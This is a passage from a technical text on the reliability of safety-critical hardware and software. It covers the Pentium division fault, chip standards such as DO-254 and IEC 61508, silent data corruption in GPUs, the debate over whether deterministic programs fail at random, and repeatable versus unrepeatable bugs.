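| Divisions by a spreadsheet user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

(Intel's inputs actually give about 25,000 years.) The two results differ by a factor of about 400,000.

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely, but IBM objected that real calculations favor certain patterns. The fault occurs only when the divisor is just below a number such as 3 or 9, and rounding often produces such values. For example, a computer may calculate 4.1 − 1.1 as slightly less than 3. From simulated sums with dollars and cents, IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 could trigger the fault, and that such a divisor gave a wrong answer with one numerator in 100,000.

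This accounts for only a factor of 90. The remaining factor of 4,200 comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet recalculates for 15 minutes a day at about 5,000 divisions per second. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a trade analysis from that December, calls this reasoning "transparently fallacious" because recalculation mostly repeats the same divisions, and a repeated division can't produce a new error. Gwennap also points out that IBM ignored whole numbers, which are common and safe as divisors, and that it sold a competing processor. With IBM's error probability and Intel's figure of 1,000 divisions a day, a user would encounter the fault about once in 270 years.

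Other users did far more arithmetic. Gwennap estimated that some engineering programs performed up to 100 million divisions a day, which would produce an error every three months even at Intel's probability of error per division. The Pentium's estimated mean time to a physical breakdown was 200 years. The design fault would therefore cause errors about 800 times as often as the chip would break for these engineers, but only 1/135 as often for Intel's average user.

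Edelman (1997), who worked out the mathematics of the fault, thought that evaluating the risk to Pentium users "may very well be infeasible". That seems right for millions of owners whose spreadsheets are unknown, but the risk is easy to calculate for a single program with a known operational profile (the mix of inputs it receives in use).

### Errata in later processors

Chip makers publish lists of known faults, called errata. Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium had 21, including the division fault. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on processor testing, reports that Intel and AMD have disclosed over 2,600 faults across their processor families. In one AMD erratum, a memory write that crosses a certain boundary may fail to trigger a debugging signal, but only under rare internal timing conditions. The total can't be converted to a failure rate, because it covers many designs and includes only faults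 that were found and disclosed.

Intel could not repair the Pentiums it had already sold. Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, its processors could load small corrections to their microcode, the built-in instructions that control the circuits, each time the computer started. Manufacturers can now correct some hardware faults with a software update.

Some design faults repeat less reliably than the Pentium's. Some early Intel 386 chips multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. According to Shirriff, the layout left too little electrical margin for the worst case. Intel sorted the chips and sold the faulty ones with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY". The cause was a design error, as with the thin circuit track, but manufacturing variation also affected whether a given chip failed.

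### DO-254

DO-254 (2000) grades aircraft hardware from Level A to Level D, much as DO-178C grades software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplements it with a non-binding circular, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), which describes one acceptable way to comply. The European regulator, EASA, has a counterpart, *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

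The circular first separates simple devices from complex ones. A custom chip is simple only if tests and analyses together can show that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior". A chip that just compares an 8-bit pressure reading with an 8-bit limit has 65,536 possible inputs, so testers can try them all. Developers of simple chips must still verify every function, but they need much less documentation. All other chips count as complex, and a device built entirely from simple parts may itself be complex.

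The table in the Pentium's divider was simple enough for someone to check all 2,048 entries against the mathematical limits, which would have exposed the fault. The complete divider accepts about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of double-precision numbers, even ignoring exponents, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 600 trillion years. Random tests would have been more practical. A 100 MHz Pentium could perform up to 220 billion divisions a day, enough to hit the fault about once an hour, although detecting it would have required something else to check the answers.

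The requirements for complex custom chips depend on the level:

| Level | What the FAA circular asks for |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; its use is optional |
| C | A limited set of objectives, including a design that meets the company's design standards |
| A and B | Also independent validation of the requirements, a review that traces the design to them, defined behavior under abnormal conditions, and the analyses in DO-254's Appendix B |

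One of the Appendix B methods, elemental analysis, checks whether the tests have exercised every element of the design. Engineers can do this by measuring which parts of the hardware description run during simulation. The FAA cautions that such coverage does not show that the tests are complete. Measuring coverage could easily have missed the Pentium fault, because the table's circuit contained nothing to exercise for the missing entries. Under a separate objective, developers are asked to verify timing across the full range of temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation, to target faults like the 386's.

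Aircraft makers also use commercial chips, whose design data they usually can't see. They therefore can't show that the manufacturer worked as carefully as DO-254 requires. For a complex commercial chip, the circular asks them instead to:

- assess the errata that matter for their use and verify a remedy for each
- propose a way to show that the chip's microcode is acceptable, if the manufacturer has not qualified it or if they modify it themselves
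- identify how the functions they use can fail, and pass this on to the system's safety assessment
- show, at Levels A and B, that unused functions cannot disturb the used ones
- guard against accidental changes to critical settings, also at Levels A and B.

At Levels A and B they should also consider how mature the chip is, on the grounds that strange behavior becomes less likely as more people use a chip and the manufacturer documents its errata. This argument from service experience depends on the manufacturer disclosing the faults it knows about. Between June and October 1994, for example, the published Pentium errata did not mention the chip's division fault.

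### Chips in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers chips in two annexes to its hardware volume. One lists recommended design techniques by SIL, in the same style as the software tables. The other sets conditions for putting two redundant channels on one chip. According to Analog Devices, the second annex allows a beta factor of up to 25%, compared with the usual 1% to 10%.

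A chip can have different SIL ratings for random hardware failures and systematic design faults. Analog Devices describes a "SIL 2/3" chip, whose hardware metrics meet SIL 2 and whose development process meets SIL 3. Two of these chips in parallel can serve in a SIL 3 function, but two SIL 2/2 chips cannot, because duplicating a chip doesn't make its development process more rigorous.

Combining chips also lowers the calculated rate of random hardware failures. In one of the company's examples, two chips with half a million transistors each have a combined failure rate of 140 FIT, while a single chip with a million transistors has a rate of 80 FIT. However, the FAA circular points out that once all the functions are on one chip, the user can no longer reach the connections between them to test each one. Merging the chips can therefore make design faults harder to find.

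In the third edition, the semiconductor material moves to a new volume, IEC 61508-2-1. According to exida, the new volume replaces about 27 scattered pages with over 100 pages of binding requirements. It sorts chips into classes 0, 1 and 2 and clarifies when a safety system may use class 0, the standard commercial kind. DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems Part 2-1*, a project notice from the German standards body, excludes transistors, diodes and other parts with well-known failure modes. This exclusion resembles DO-254's exemption for simple devices. For cars, Part 11 of ISO 26262 covers semiconductors, but only as guidance (ISO, 2018).

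### Radiation upsets

Chips can also produce wrong results without a design fault. Neutrons from space, or alpha particles from the chip's own packaging, can flip a stored bit. Analog Devices cites an IEC 61508 figure of 1,000 FIT per megabyte of memory. If every flip were dangerous, one unprotected megabyte would fail at ten times the rate SIL 3 allows for a whole safety function. Error-correcting memory uses extra stored bits to correct single flips.

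The standards' wording fits these upsets poorly, as Morgan observed, and manufacturers have had to interpret it loosely. Microchip defines random hardware failures as the result of degradation but also includes recoverable errors that leave no damage. Infineon counts upsets in the chip's failure rate. Counting them is reasonable because engineers can estimate their rate by simulation and by putting chips in a particle beam, as the blog Computer Architecture Today describes. The estimate holds only for similar surroundings, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that upsets may matter more if companies put data centers in space.

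### Cores that silently miscalculate

In 2021, engineers at Google (in *Cores That Don't Count*) and Meta described another kind of failure in their data centers. A few processors had cores (the units that carry out instructions) that got certain calculations wrong and gave no warning. Meta found this problem, now called silent data corruption, in about one machine in 1,000, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

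More recent work shows that these defects affect some instructions much more than others. *ITHICA* (2026) analyzed 93 defective servers, of which 44% made errors in more than one type of instruction. Almost 93% of the errors came from floating-point instructions, which handle fractions, and vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor (GPU) and found that most of the resulting errors changed more than one bit. Tests that imitate a defect by flipping a single bit would therefore fail to reproduce most of these errors.

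Training large AI models has made the problem more visible, because thousands of GPUs work on one calculation for weeks. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the data centers of the Chinese internet company ByteDance in *SDCs in the Wild*. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. At least six went visibly wrong at different points, while others ran normally.

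When the researchers reran the calculation that had revealed each GPU's defect, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. One made errors only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. Error-correcting memory did not help, because the faults were in the calculating circuits. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, which is a concern under IEC 61508, where a chip's self-tests count toward diagnostic coverage. However, these GPUs were not built for safety functions, and silent errors are only one part of a chip's dangerous failures.

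Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to aging, and the manufacturer's analysis pointed to a slow change in electrical resistance. The dates alone are weak evidence of aging, since a GPU that left the factory with a very rare error might also go unnoticed for a year. The error rates usually rose once the errors had begun, which is stronger evidence.

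Two sets of figures allow a rough estimate of the rate of silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's report of a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, with silent corruption causing 1.4% of failures, which is about 300 FIT per GPU. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 500 FIT. The two rates are surprisingly close for such small numbers of events. However, Computer Architecture Today calls measuring the rate of silent errors "a contradiction in terms", and both rates include only corruption that somebody noticed.

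### Three failures compared

The tests of cause, cure and predictability give different results for the three kinds of failure:

| | Radiation upset | Pentium division fault | Defective GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips affected | Any chip, by chance | Every chip of that design | A few chips of a design |
| If the calculation is repeated | Correct once the bit is restored | Wrong every time | Wrong from every time to once in 100 million |
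| Cause | Neither: no damage and no mistake | Systematic | Random if the chip aged, mixed if it left the factory defective |
| Cure | Mostly random: protection reduces the errors | Systematic: a corrected table | Mostly random: a new chip works but may fail later |
| Predictability | Random: beam tests give a rate | Depends on the user's divisions | Rough rate for a fleet, none for a single chip |

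The fault in the defective GPU fits mostly under random hardware failures, but it looks much more like a software bug to an engineer debugging it, because it depends on the data and the chip passes ordinary tests. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks searching the program before they suspect the hardware.

Comparing two chips distinguishes a random hardware defect from a design fault better than the symptoms do. ByteDance finds defective GPUs by running the same training step on two groups of GPUs and looking for the first number that differs. The method works because two GPUs rarely have the same defect, and the company has used it to resolve 40 incidents. It would not have revealed the Pentium's design fault, because two flawed Pentiums would both have returned the same wrong answer, 4,195,579.

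## Whether a deterministic program can fail at random

A flawed Pentium got the same divisions wrong every time. Intel and IBM could still estimate how often users would encounter an error, because nobody knew in advance which divisions a user would perform. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering, made the general version of this argument in the 1980s and later repeated it in a message to a mailing list. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Ricque, 2015) quotes the message. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. But nobody knows when they will recur, so the program's failures over time form a random process.

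Some engineers on the list disagreed. Tudor replied that running software is not a random process, and that Littlewood had admitted this by saying that software fails systematically. Ricque argued that a failure means the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or something has happened in the hardware. These are reasonable descriptions of why failures happen, but Littlewood's argument is about when they happen. Anyone who finds the overflow in the tank's controller can say exactly which pressure surges will trigger it, but the operators still can't say whether the next surge will be one of them.

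In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) accept that a software fault causes a failure through a deterministic mechanism, but they do not accept that the sequence of failures over time is deterministic. They call the usual contrast between random and systematic failures "somewhat misleading" because it suggests that engineers do not need probability to deal with systematic failures.

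### The probability of a failing input

Littlewood and Strigini define an input as everything that affects one run of a program, including the contents of its memory, so that the same input always produces the same output. For example, the tank's controller compares two successive pressure readings, so its input includes the earlier reading.

The failure region is the set of inputs on which the program gives a wrong result. The operational profile gives the probability of each input in use. The probability of failure on demand, p, is the total probability of the inputs in the failure region:

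p = Σ P(x), summed over every input x in the failure region

Suppose a program accepts a million different inputs and gives a wrong result on exactly one of them.

| How people use the program | Probability of failure on demand | Average number of demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| All million inputs are equally likely | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| Only 1,000 inputs occur, equally often, including the failing one | 0.001 | 1,000 |
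| Only 1,000 inputs occur, and the failing one is not among them | 0 | Never fails |

The code is the same in every row. Likewise, the tank's controller fails on one surge in fifty only because one surge in fifty is fast enough to overflow the variable. The same controller would never fail for this reason at a plant where pressure always rises slowly. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the same definition to language models, whose users also differ in what they ask and what they count as a failure.

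The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor measure of its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini measure a fault by its "size", the probability that an input triggers it, and report that sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude within one program. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, because one programmer may need several corrections to remove a failure region that another removes with one.

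An estimate of p from past use applies to future use only if the operational profile stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the past and future profiles must be identical, not just similar. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If this combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in a new application, the record will be misleading, even though the two profiles differ at only one point.

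The two profiles don't have to be exactly identical. If the new profile moves a total probability of 0.0001 from some inputs to others, p can change by at most 0.0001, wherever the failure region is. That would be tolerable for a target of 0.001 but not for one of 0.0001. This also assumes that the software leaves maintenance mode before the next demand. It is hard to show that the difference between the profiles is that small when nobody has listed all the inputs.

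### Conditions for a Bernoulli process

A Bernoulli process is a series of trials like repeated tosses of the same coin. Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) explains how a deterministic program can produce one. For every past run, an engineer writes the input on a ball and puts the ball in an urn. The ball is white if the program gave the right result and black if it did not. The input alone determines the color. But if someone repeatedly stirs the urn, draws a ball, notes its color and puts it back, the sequence of colors is random. The probability of failure is the proportion of black balls.

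Real demands may not arrive like balls from a well-stirred urn, so an engineer who wants to use this model has to show that:

- each trial has a definite beginning and end, and either succeeds or fails
- the program starts every trial from the same known state
- the result of one trial does not affect the probability of failure in another
- the probability of failure stays constant
- somebody notices every failure.

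If these conditions hold, the probability that the first failure comes on demand number k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average wait is 1/p demands, or 50 surges for the overflow.

Few programs have no memory at all, but Ladkin and Littlewood accept programs that are "effectively stateless". Their example is a controller that acts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to remember earlier temperatures, but an analyst can treat it as two functions, one that calculates the rate of rise and one that responds to that rate without needing any memory. They also accept a program that regularly returns to its starting state, if the analyst counts the whole sequence of readings in between as a single input. The Linux kernel, however, leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup to help it generate random numbers, so its runs do not all start from the same state.

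For software that operates continuously, the equivalent model is the Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The time to the next failure follows the same exponential law as for hardware. If the software performs r independent runs per hour, λ is approximately r × p. A controller that runs its program 100 times a second performs 360,000 runs an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would require p below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. But the runs are rarely independent, since sensor readings change little in a hundredth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini therefore often treat a long stretch of operation as one input.

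Independence matters because failing inputs may come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with an extra parameter, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000 in the long run. A program whose failures are independent has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without a failure. One whose failures come in runs that average ten has about a 90% chance. A failure-free record is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability when failures cluster. Salako and Zhao point out that an assessor can have good reason to assume independence but can never be certain of it. The assumption is most plausible when demands are rare and the system resets between them.

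### The 2022 exchange

In January 2022, the first issue of the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* carried Daniels and Tudor's case against treating software execution as a Bernoulli process. They accept that each run either succeeds or fails, but argue that the probability of success is usually not constant. Their counterexamples include the following:

- A program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, but on run 65,536 the counter wraps around to zero and the program gives a wrong output.
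- A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. It works for 35,040 hours and fails the next day.
- The Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight in 1996 ended in its destruction, used software from Ariane 4. Daniels and Tudor cite it to show how a small change in operational profile can lead to a catastrophic failure.
- A million copies of a program that run for one hour each give a million hours of experience, but no evidence that any copy will keep working for two hours.

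In July, Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these cases break the model's conditions, so they can't show that it is flawed. Daniels and Tudor never define a trial for the counter, and each run changes the starting state of the next. Ladkin contrasts this with a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The device must issue a shutdown command when its input signal stays high for a set time, and it then clears all its memory. Each demand on the device has a known starting state, a trigger and an outcome. If the program with the counter also cleared its memory after each run, the counter would never reach its limit.

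The counter's average failure probability is one in 65,536, but this figure is useless for predicting the next run. Anyone who knows the counter's value can predict every failure, and without that knowledge an observer will be badly misled by the first 65,535 successes. Daniels and Tudor are therefore right that a Bernoulli process does not describe this program, and Ladkin agrees.

On the leap-day bug, Ladkin objects that the date is an input. All future dates are outside the profile observed so far, so 35,040 hours of success on other dates cannot justify confidence about 29 February. Ladkin adds that anyone who counts hours should use a Poisson process or similar, because three hours of operation might contain no trials or 500 trials.

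The leap-day bug can have a meaningful failure probability. Suppose the tank's controller works on every date except 29 February, and dangerous surges come years apart on unpredictable days. About one surge in 1,461 will fall on a leap day, so the probability of failure on demand is about 0.0007. The program is still deterministic, and the randomness comes entirely from the dates of the surges. Testers who chose simulated dates at random would trigger the bug about once in 1,461 tests.

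In a letter to the journal in May, Littlewood and Strigini sort Daniels and Tudor's objections into those about the misuse of a model, the validity of a model and the adequacy of the evidence. They consider the leap-day example a case of misuse, because a proper test would sample all the dates on which the system will operate.

Whether the Bernoulli model is valid depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini find it reasonable for reactor protection, where demands may be a year apart and there are good arguments that the probability of failure on demand stays roughly constant for some time. For systems that do not meet the model's conditions, they point to a large literature on more general models, which Daniels and Tudor do not discuss. Daniels and Tudor do allow that the Bernoulli model may suit a simple software interlock with no memory.

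Whether the evidence is adequate depends on how many trials an assessor needs to estimate p. These writers all agree that testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates in advance. This limits what people can learn about p, but it does not show that p is meaningless.

Ladkin's answer to the example of a million copies is less convincing. Ladkin treats one trial on each of a million copies as equivalent to a million trials on one copy. That is correct if every trial starts from the same state. But a program that slowly fills its memory could pass a million one-hour tests and still fail on its second day of continuous running. A Poisson process has a constant failure rate, so it would not describe this program.

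Derek Jones (2022), in *Two Preprints*, raised a different objection on the mailing list. A real program contains many mistakes, each with its own probability of causing a failure, so Jones thinks that a Bernoulli process suits only very simple systems. But demands on a program with many mistakes still form a Bernoulli process, as long as the other conditions hold and nobody changes the program, because the separate probabilities combine into a single probability of failure per demand. For example, if three faults with separate failure regions have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.00005, each demand has a 0.00125 probability of failure.

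In a later message, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Jones identifies the urn model with Pólya's urn. In Pólya's urn, unlike Ladkin's, each draw adds another ball of the same color and so changes the later probabilities.

### Inputs that nobody knew about

Ladkin and Littlewood and Strigini show that a deterministic program's failures can form a Bernoulli process, and that reactor protection is a plausible example. They do not show how many other safety systems meet the conditions for this. Daniels and Tudor show that an engineer who ignores those conditions can become confident in a program that is about to fail.

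It is unclear how often engineers make this mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that Daniels and Tudor give no examples from practice, but Ladkin writes that safety consultants have many anecdotes about clients who want to take a number of failure-free hours from IEC 61508 and apply it to their software without further analysis. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that this is wrong.

Even a careful engineer may not know all of a program's inputs. Ladkin retells an experiment in which a team took a ship through an area of the North Sea where someone was jamming GPS. The ship's radar stopped working, although its manufacturer said that it did not use GPS. The team eventually found that one small component relied on GPS for timing. Years of good service in places with a GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence. Ladkin's remedy is to forbid unanalyzed library code in critical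 systems, which is sensible but requires access to the code. For commercial software that a buyer can't inspect, Daniels and Tudor's warning about changed environments remains serious.

### Chance and ignorance

"Probability" can describe how often something happens or how unsure a person is about it. Engineers call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The proportion of surges fast enough to trigger the overflow is aleatory, because it would still be one in fifty if everyone knew about the bug. Whether the controller contains an overflow is epistemic, because the code either has the fault or does not, and an inspector could settle the question by finding it.

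In Littlewood and Strigini's account of software failure, nobody knows which inputs will arrive or where the failure region is. For a given program and operational profile, the failure probability p is fixed but unknown, so an assessor can have a degree of belief about its value. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) takes this approach, modelling failures as a Bernoulli process and uncertainty about p with a separate probability distribution.

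Confusing the two can lead to large errors. Suppose a plant's assessor is 90% sure that its controller has no dangerous fault. If it has one, it fails on one demand in fifty. The assessor's probability of failure on the next demand is 10% × 0.02 = 0.002. If a different controller is known to fail independently on one demand in 500, its probability for the next demand is also 0.002. The results over 1,000 demands are very different:

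| | Fails on one demand in 500 | 10% chance of a fault that fails on one demand in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on the next demand | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Probability of at least one failure in 1,000 demands | 86% | 10% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 demands | 2 | 2 |
| Expected failures if any occur | About 2 | About 20 |

The doubtful controller is more likely to handle all 1,000 demands without failing, but if it is faulty, it will keep failing until somebody corrects it. Other plants with the same program would have the same fault. Reporting only the figure of 0.002 hides this difference.

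Ladkin (2022, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*), in a first reaction to Daniels and Tudor's paper, complained that they never discuss confidence, although a statistical test of software, like one of memory chips, can only show with some level of confidence that the failure probability is below a limit.

Ladkin's July paper goes further and attributes to Daniels and Tudor an outdated idea of probability as something inherent in an object. Its claim that nobody holds this view now seems too strong, because Ladkin also quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter's list of current conceptions of probability. That list includes "propensity", the idea that a situation has a built-in tendency to produce certain outcomes. Spiegelhalter himself thinks that probability does not really exist, except possibly at the subatomic level. Littlewood's argument requires only that the inputs are uncertain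 and that their frequencies are stable enough to estimate, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

### Is hardware any different?

The growth of a crack in a resistor depends on the temperature, the electrical load and tiny flaws in the material, and someone who knew all of these precisely enough could predict when the resistor would fail. Engineers use a failure rate because they do not know these details. If determinism ruled out a failure probability for software, it would rule one out for most hardware too. On Spiegelhalter's view, the best candidate for a truly random failure would be a memory bit flipped by an alpha particle from radioactive decay, which hardly fits IEC 61508's definition of a random hardware failure.

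However, the probability of failure on demand for hardware is usually the average fraction of time a device is unavailable. Ladkin's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes this from the constant probability of failure on each demand in a Bernoulli process. If the tank's transmitter breaks in March, it will miss every surge until a technician repairs it. The controller with the overflow will miss a fast surge but can respond correctly to a slow one an hour later. Both figures can still be used in one calculation for the next surge, but they can't be combined in the same way for several surges in a row.

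Multiple copies also provide different evidence about hardware than about software. Each of a thousand transmitters has its own microscopic flaws, so engineers can learn from their failures how such flaws vary. A thousand controllers running the same program share one failure region. Their combined experience helps engineers estimate how often inputs fall in that region, but engineers can learn little from it about the failure region of the next program.

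Changed conditions affect both hardware and software, but hardware failure rates usually change more smoothly. An engineer who knows a part's activation energy can estimate in advance how much extra heat will raise its failure rate. If a plant speeds up its process so that every surge is fast, the probability that the overflow causes a failure rises from 0.02 to 1, which an engineer could predict only after finding the bug.

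## Repeatable and unrepeatable software bugs

The overflow in the tank's controller is easy to reproduce once someone has found it, because the same two pressure readings make the program fail every time. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) calls this kind of bug a Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom. Other bugs cause a failure once and then not again, even when a tester repeats every input. Gray calls these Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. They go away when the program tries again or someone looks for them.

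Later writers added two more terms. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, define them roughly as follows:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bohrbug | Fails every time under the same set of conditions |
| Mandelbug | Has causes so complex or obscure that its failures look random |
| Heisenbug | A Mandelbug that disappears or changes when someone examines it |
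| Aging-related bug | A Mandelbug whose effects build up while the program runs |

The term "Mandelbug" alludes to the Mandelbrot set, an intricate mathematical shape. It covers most of what Gray meant by "Heisenbug", which is now often used in the narrower sense given in the table.

The definitions overlap. Gray lists counter overflows among the bugs that a retry usually cures, because resetting the program also resets the counter. Under the later scheme, Daniels and Tudor's counter, which wraps around on run 65,536, is an aging-related bug, but it is also a Bohrbug for anyone who knows the counter's value, because the program always fails at the same count. *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study* (Chillarege, 2011) argues that the definitions cause confusion because they don't refer to what triggers a failure.

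### A race condition

In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which two activities happen to run. Suppose the tank's controller has two threads, which are sequences of instructions that share a processor and its memory. The lamp thread blinks a light on the control panel. The shutdown thread sends the valve a close command when the pressure first passes 2.6 bar, and it can interrupt the lamp thread at any point.

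Both threads keep their commands in one stored number. Adding 1 orders the valve to close and adding 2 turns on the lamp, so 3 means both. To change the number, a thread must read it, add to it and write back the result. The number is 0 when a pressure surge arrives.

| Step | Order that works | Stored number | Order that fails | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shutdown thread reads 0 | 0 | Lamp thread reads 0 | 0 |
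| 2 | Shutdown thread adds 1 and writes 1 | 1 | Shutdown thread interrupts and reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Lamp thread reads 1 | 1 | Shutdown thread adds 1 and writes 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Lamp thread adds 2 and writes 3 | 3 | Lamp thread resumes, adds 2 to its old 0 and writes 2 | 2 |
| Result | Valve closes, lamp lights | | Valve stays open, lamp lights | |

When the steps run in the order that causes the failure, the command to close the valve lasts only a few millionths of a second, which is too short for the valve to move. The shutdown thread has already sent its command and doesn't repeat it. The programmer could have prevented this with a lock, which stops one thread from using the number until the other has finished with it.

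Suppose the lamp thread changes the number twice a second and takes five microseconds each time. The controller is then vulnerable for 10 microseconds in every second, so it will miss about one surge in 100,000. This estimate applies if the timing of the surges is unrelated to the lamp. If a pump causes them, and its timer runs in step with the lamp's, the controller could miss every surge or none.

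This program is deterministic. With the same memory contents, the same pressure readings and an interruption at the same instruction, it will write 2 every time. But someone who records only the pressure will see one surge close the valve and an identical surge leave it open. If the moment of the interruption counts as part of the input, as it would for Littlewood and Strigini, the race condition has a failure region like any other bug.

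An engineer who investigates the race may change how often it happens. Stopping the program and stepping through one thread at a time always produces the order that works. Adding a command to print a message can make the bug more frequent. Weiss and colleagues estimate that such a command takes several milliseconds. If it took five, and the engineer put it between the lamp thread's read and write, the controller would miss about one surge in 100. But if both threads print to the same screen, one may have to wait for the other, and the bug may vanish.

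### How common are unrepeatable bugs?

Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which sold systems designed to keep running when a part failed. Over seven months, customers reported 166 system failures from more than 2,000 systems with about 1,300 years of combined operation. Gray estimated that the true number was twice as high. After excluding failures of unduplicated disks and of new products with recurring faults, Gray attributed 42% of the remaining 107 failures to administration, 25% to software and 18% to hardware.

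Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs. Even so, software brought down a system only about once in 50 years. He thought testing and use had removed most of the repeatable bugs (Bohrbugs), and that Tandem's systems survived the remaining unrepeatable ones (Heisenbugs) by retrying the operation that failed.

To check this, Gray examined the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues print jobs, on several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a twin process retried the operation. Only one of 132 software faults also stopped the twin.

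This is good evidence that retrying worked, but a poor count of the bugs. The logs included only faults that the spooler's checks detected, so a repeatable bug that printed the wrong total without triggering a check would not appear. The logs may also have included the same bug many times.

*An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classified faults discovered in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. Weiss and colleagues report that, of the 520 faults, 61.4% were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs, including the 4.4% of all faults that were aging-related. Chillarege estimated a similar share of Mandelbugs, roughly 20 to 40%, for a software product in service. That share seemed to fall as the product aged, although by Gray's explanation it should rise as users expose the Bohrbugs and programmers fix them. Chillarege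 warns against generalizing from one product.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) give a newer census in *PROBE*, a benchmark for AI systems that search for bugs. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and used language models to identify the existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They sorted 2,444 of these bugs by what someone needs to observe the failure. A specific input was enough for 74.3%, and ordinary use for another 4.3%. A further 10.8% needed a particular environment, such as one version of an operating system. Only 6.8% depended on timing, concurrency or load.

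| Source | What it counted | Share that was hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | 132 faults that stopped a spooler process | 99% |
| Grottke and colleagues | 520 faults in NASA mission software | 36.5% |
| Chillarege | Bugs in one product in service | About 20–40% |
| Paina and colleagues | 2,444 bugs that maintainers fixed | 6.8% |

The lowest figure may be too low for safety systems. Paina and colleagues chose projects that need no special hardware or internet access, and maintainers are less likely to fix a bug they can't reproduce. But their timing category includes failures that need a very large input, many of which are repeatable. The data also contain errors; the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand.

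The shares differ partly because Gray counted interruptions in service, whereas the others counted bugs. A program could contain mostly Bohrbugs and still fail mostly because of Heisenbugs, if its users have learned to avoid the inputs that always cause failures. The best test of Gray's explanation would compare bugs that testers caught with bugs that escaped. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs of each kind and found that the escaped ones were concentrated in older, frequently changed code, but it did not sort the bugs by repeatability. A literature review, *Learning Software Bug Reports* (2025), finds that research on bug reports has neglected Mandelbugs.

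### Retrying and switching to a copy

Retrying works against the race because the timing is different the second time. Suppose the shutdown thread checks the stored number a hundredth of a second later and adds 1 again if its command is missing. The lamp thread's next change is almost half a second away, so the second attempt succeeds. Repeating the calculation does not help with the overflow.

An identical second controller helps against the race for the same reason. If either controller can close the valve and their clocks are independent, both will lose the command on only about one surge in 10 billion. The overflow has a beta factor of 100%, because it always disables both controllers, while the race has a beta factor close to zero.

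The copies must not run in lockstep, executing the same instructions at the same moment. Gray points out that lockstep protects well against broken hardware but not against Heisenbugs, since both copies reach the bug together and fail in the same way. Tandem's main alternative was the process pair, in which one process does the work and sends each important change of state to a backup on another processor. If the first process detects an error, it stops, and the backup continues from the last saved state. Sending a description of the change, rather than a copy of the memory, makes the backup less likely to inherit corrupted data.

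Programmers found these pairs hard to write, so Gray recommended a simpler kind in which the backup starts with no information about the work in progress. The database then undoes every unfinished transaction and runs it again from the original request.

Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS mainframe operating system, in which recovery routines covered about 90% of software faults and kept the system running in 76% of those cases. Gray concludes that the routines cut software failures by a factor of four. That is correct for the faults they covered, but the reduction across all software faults is about a factor of three.

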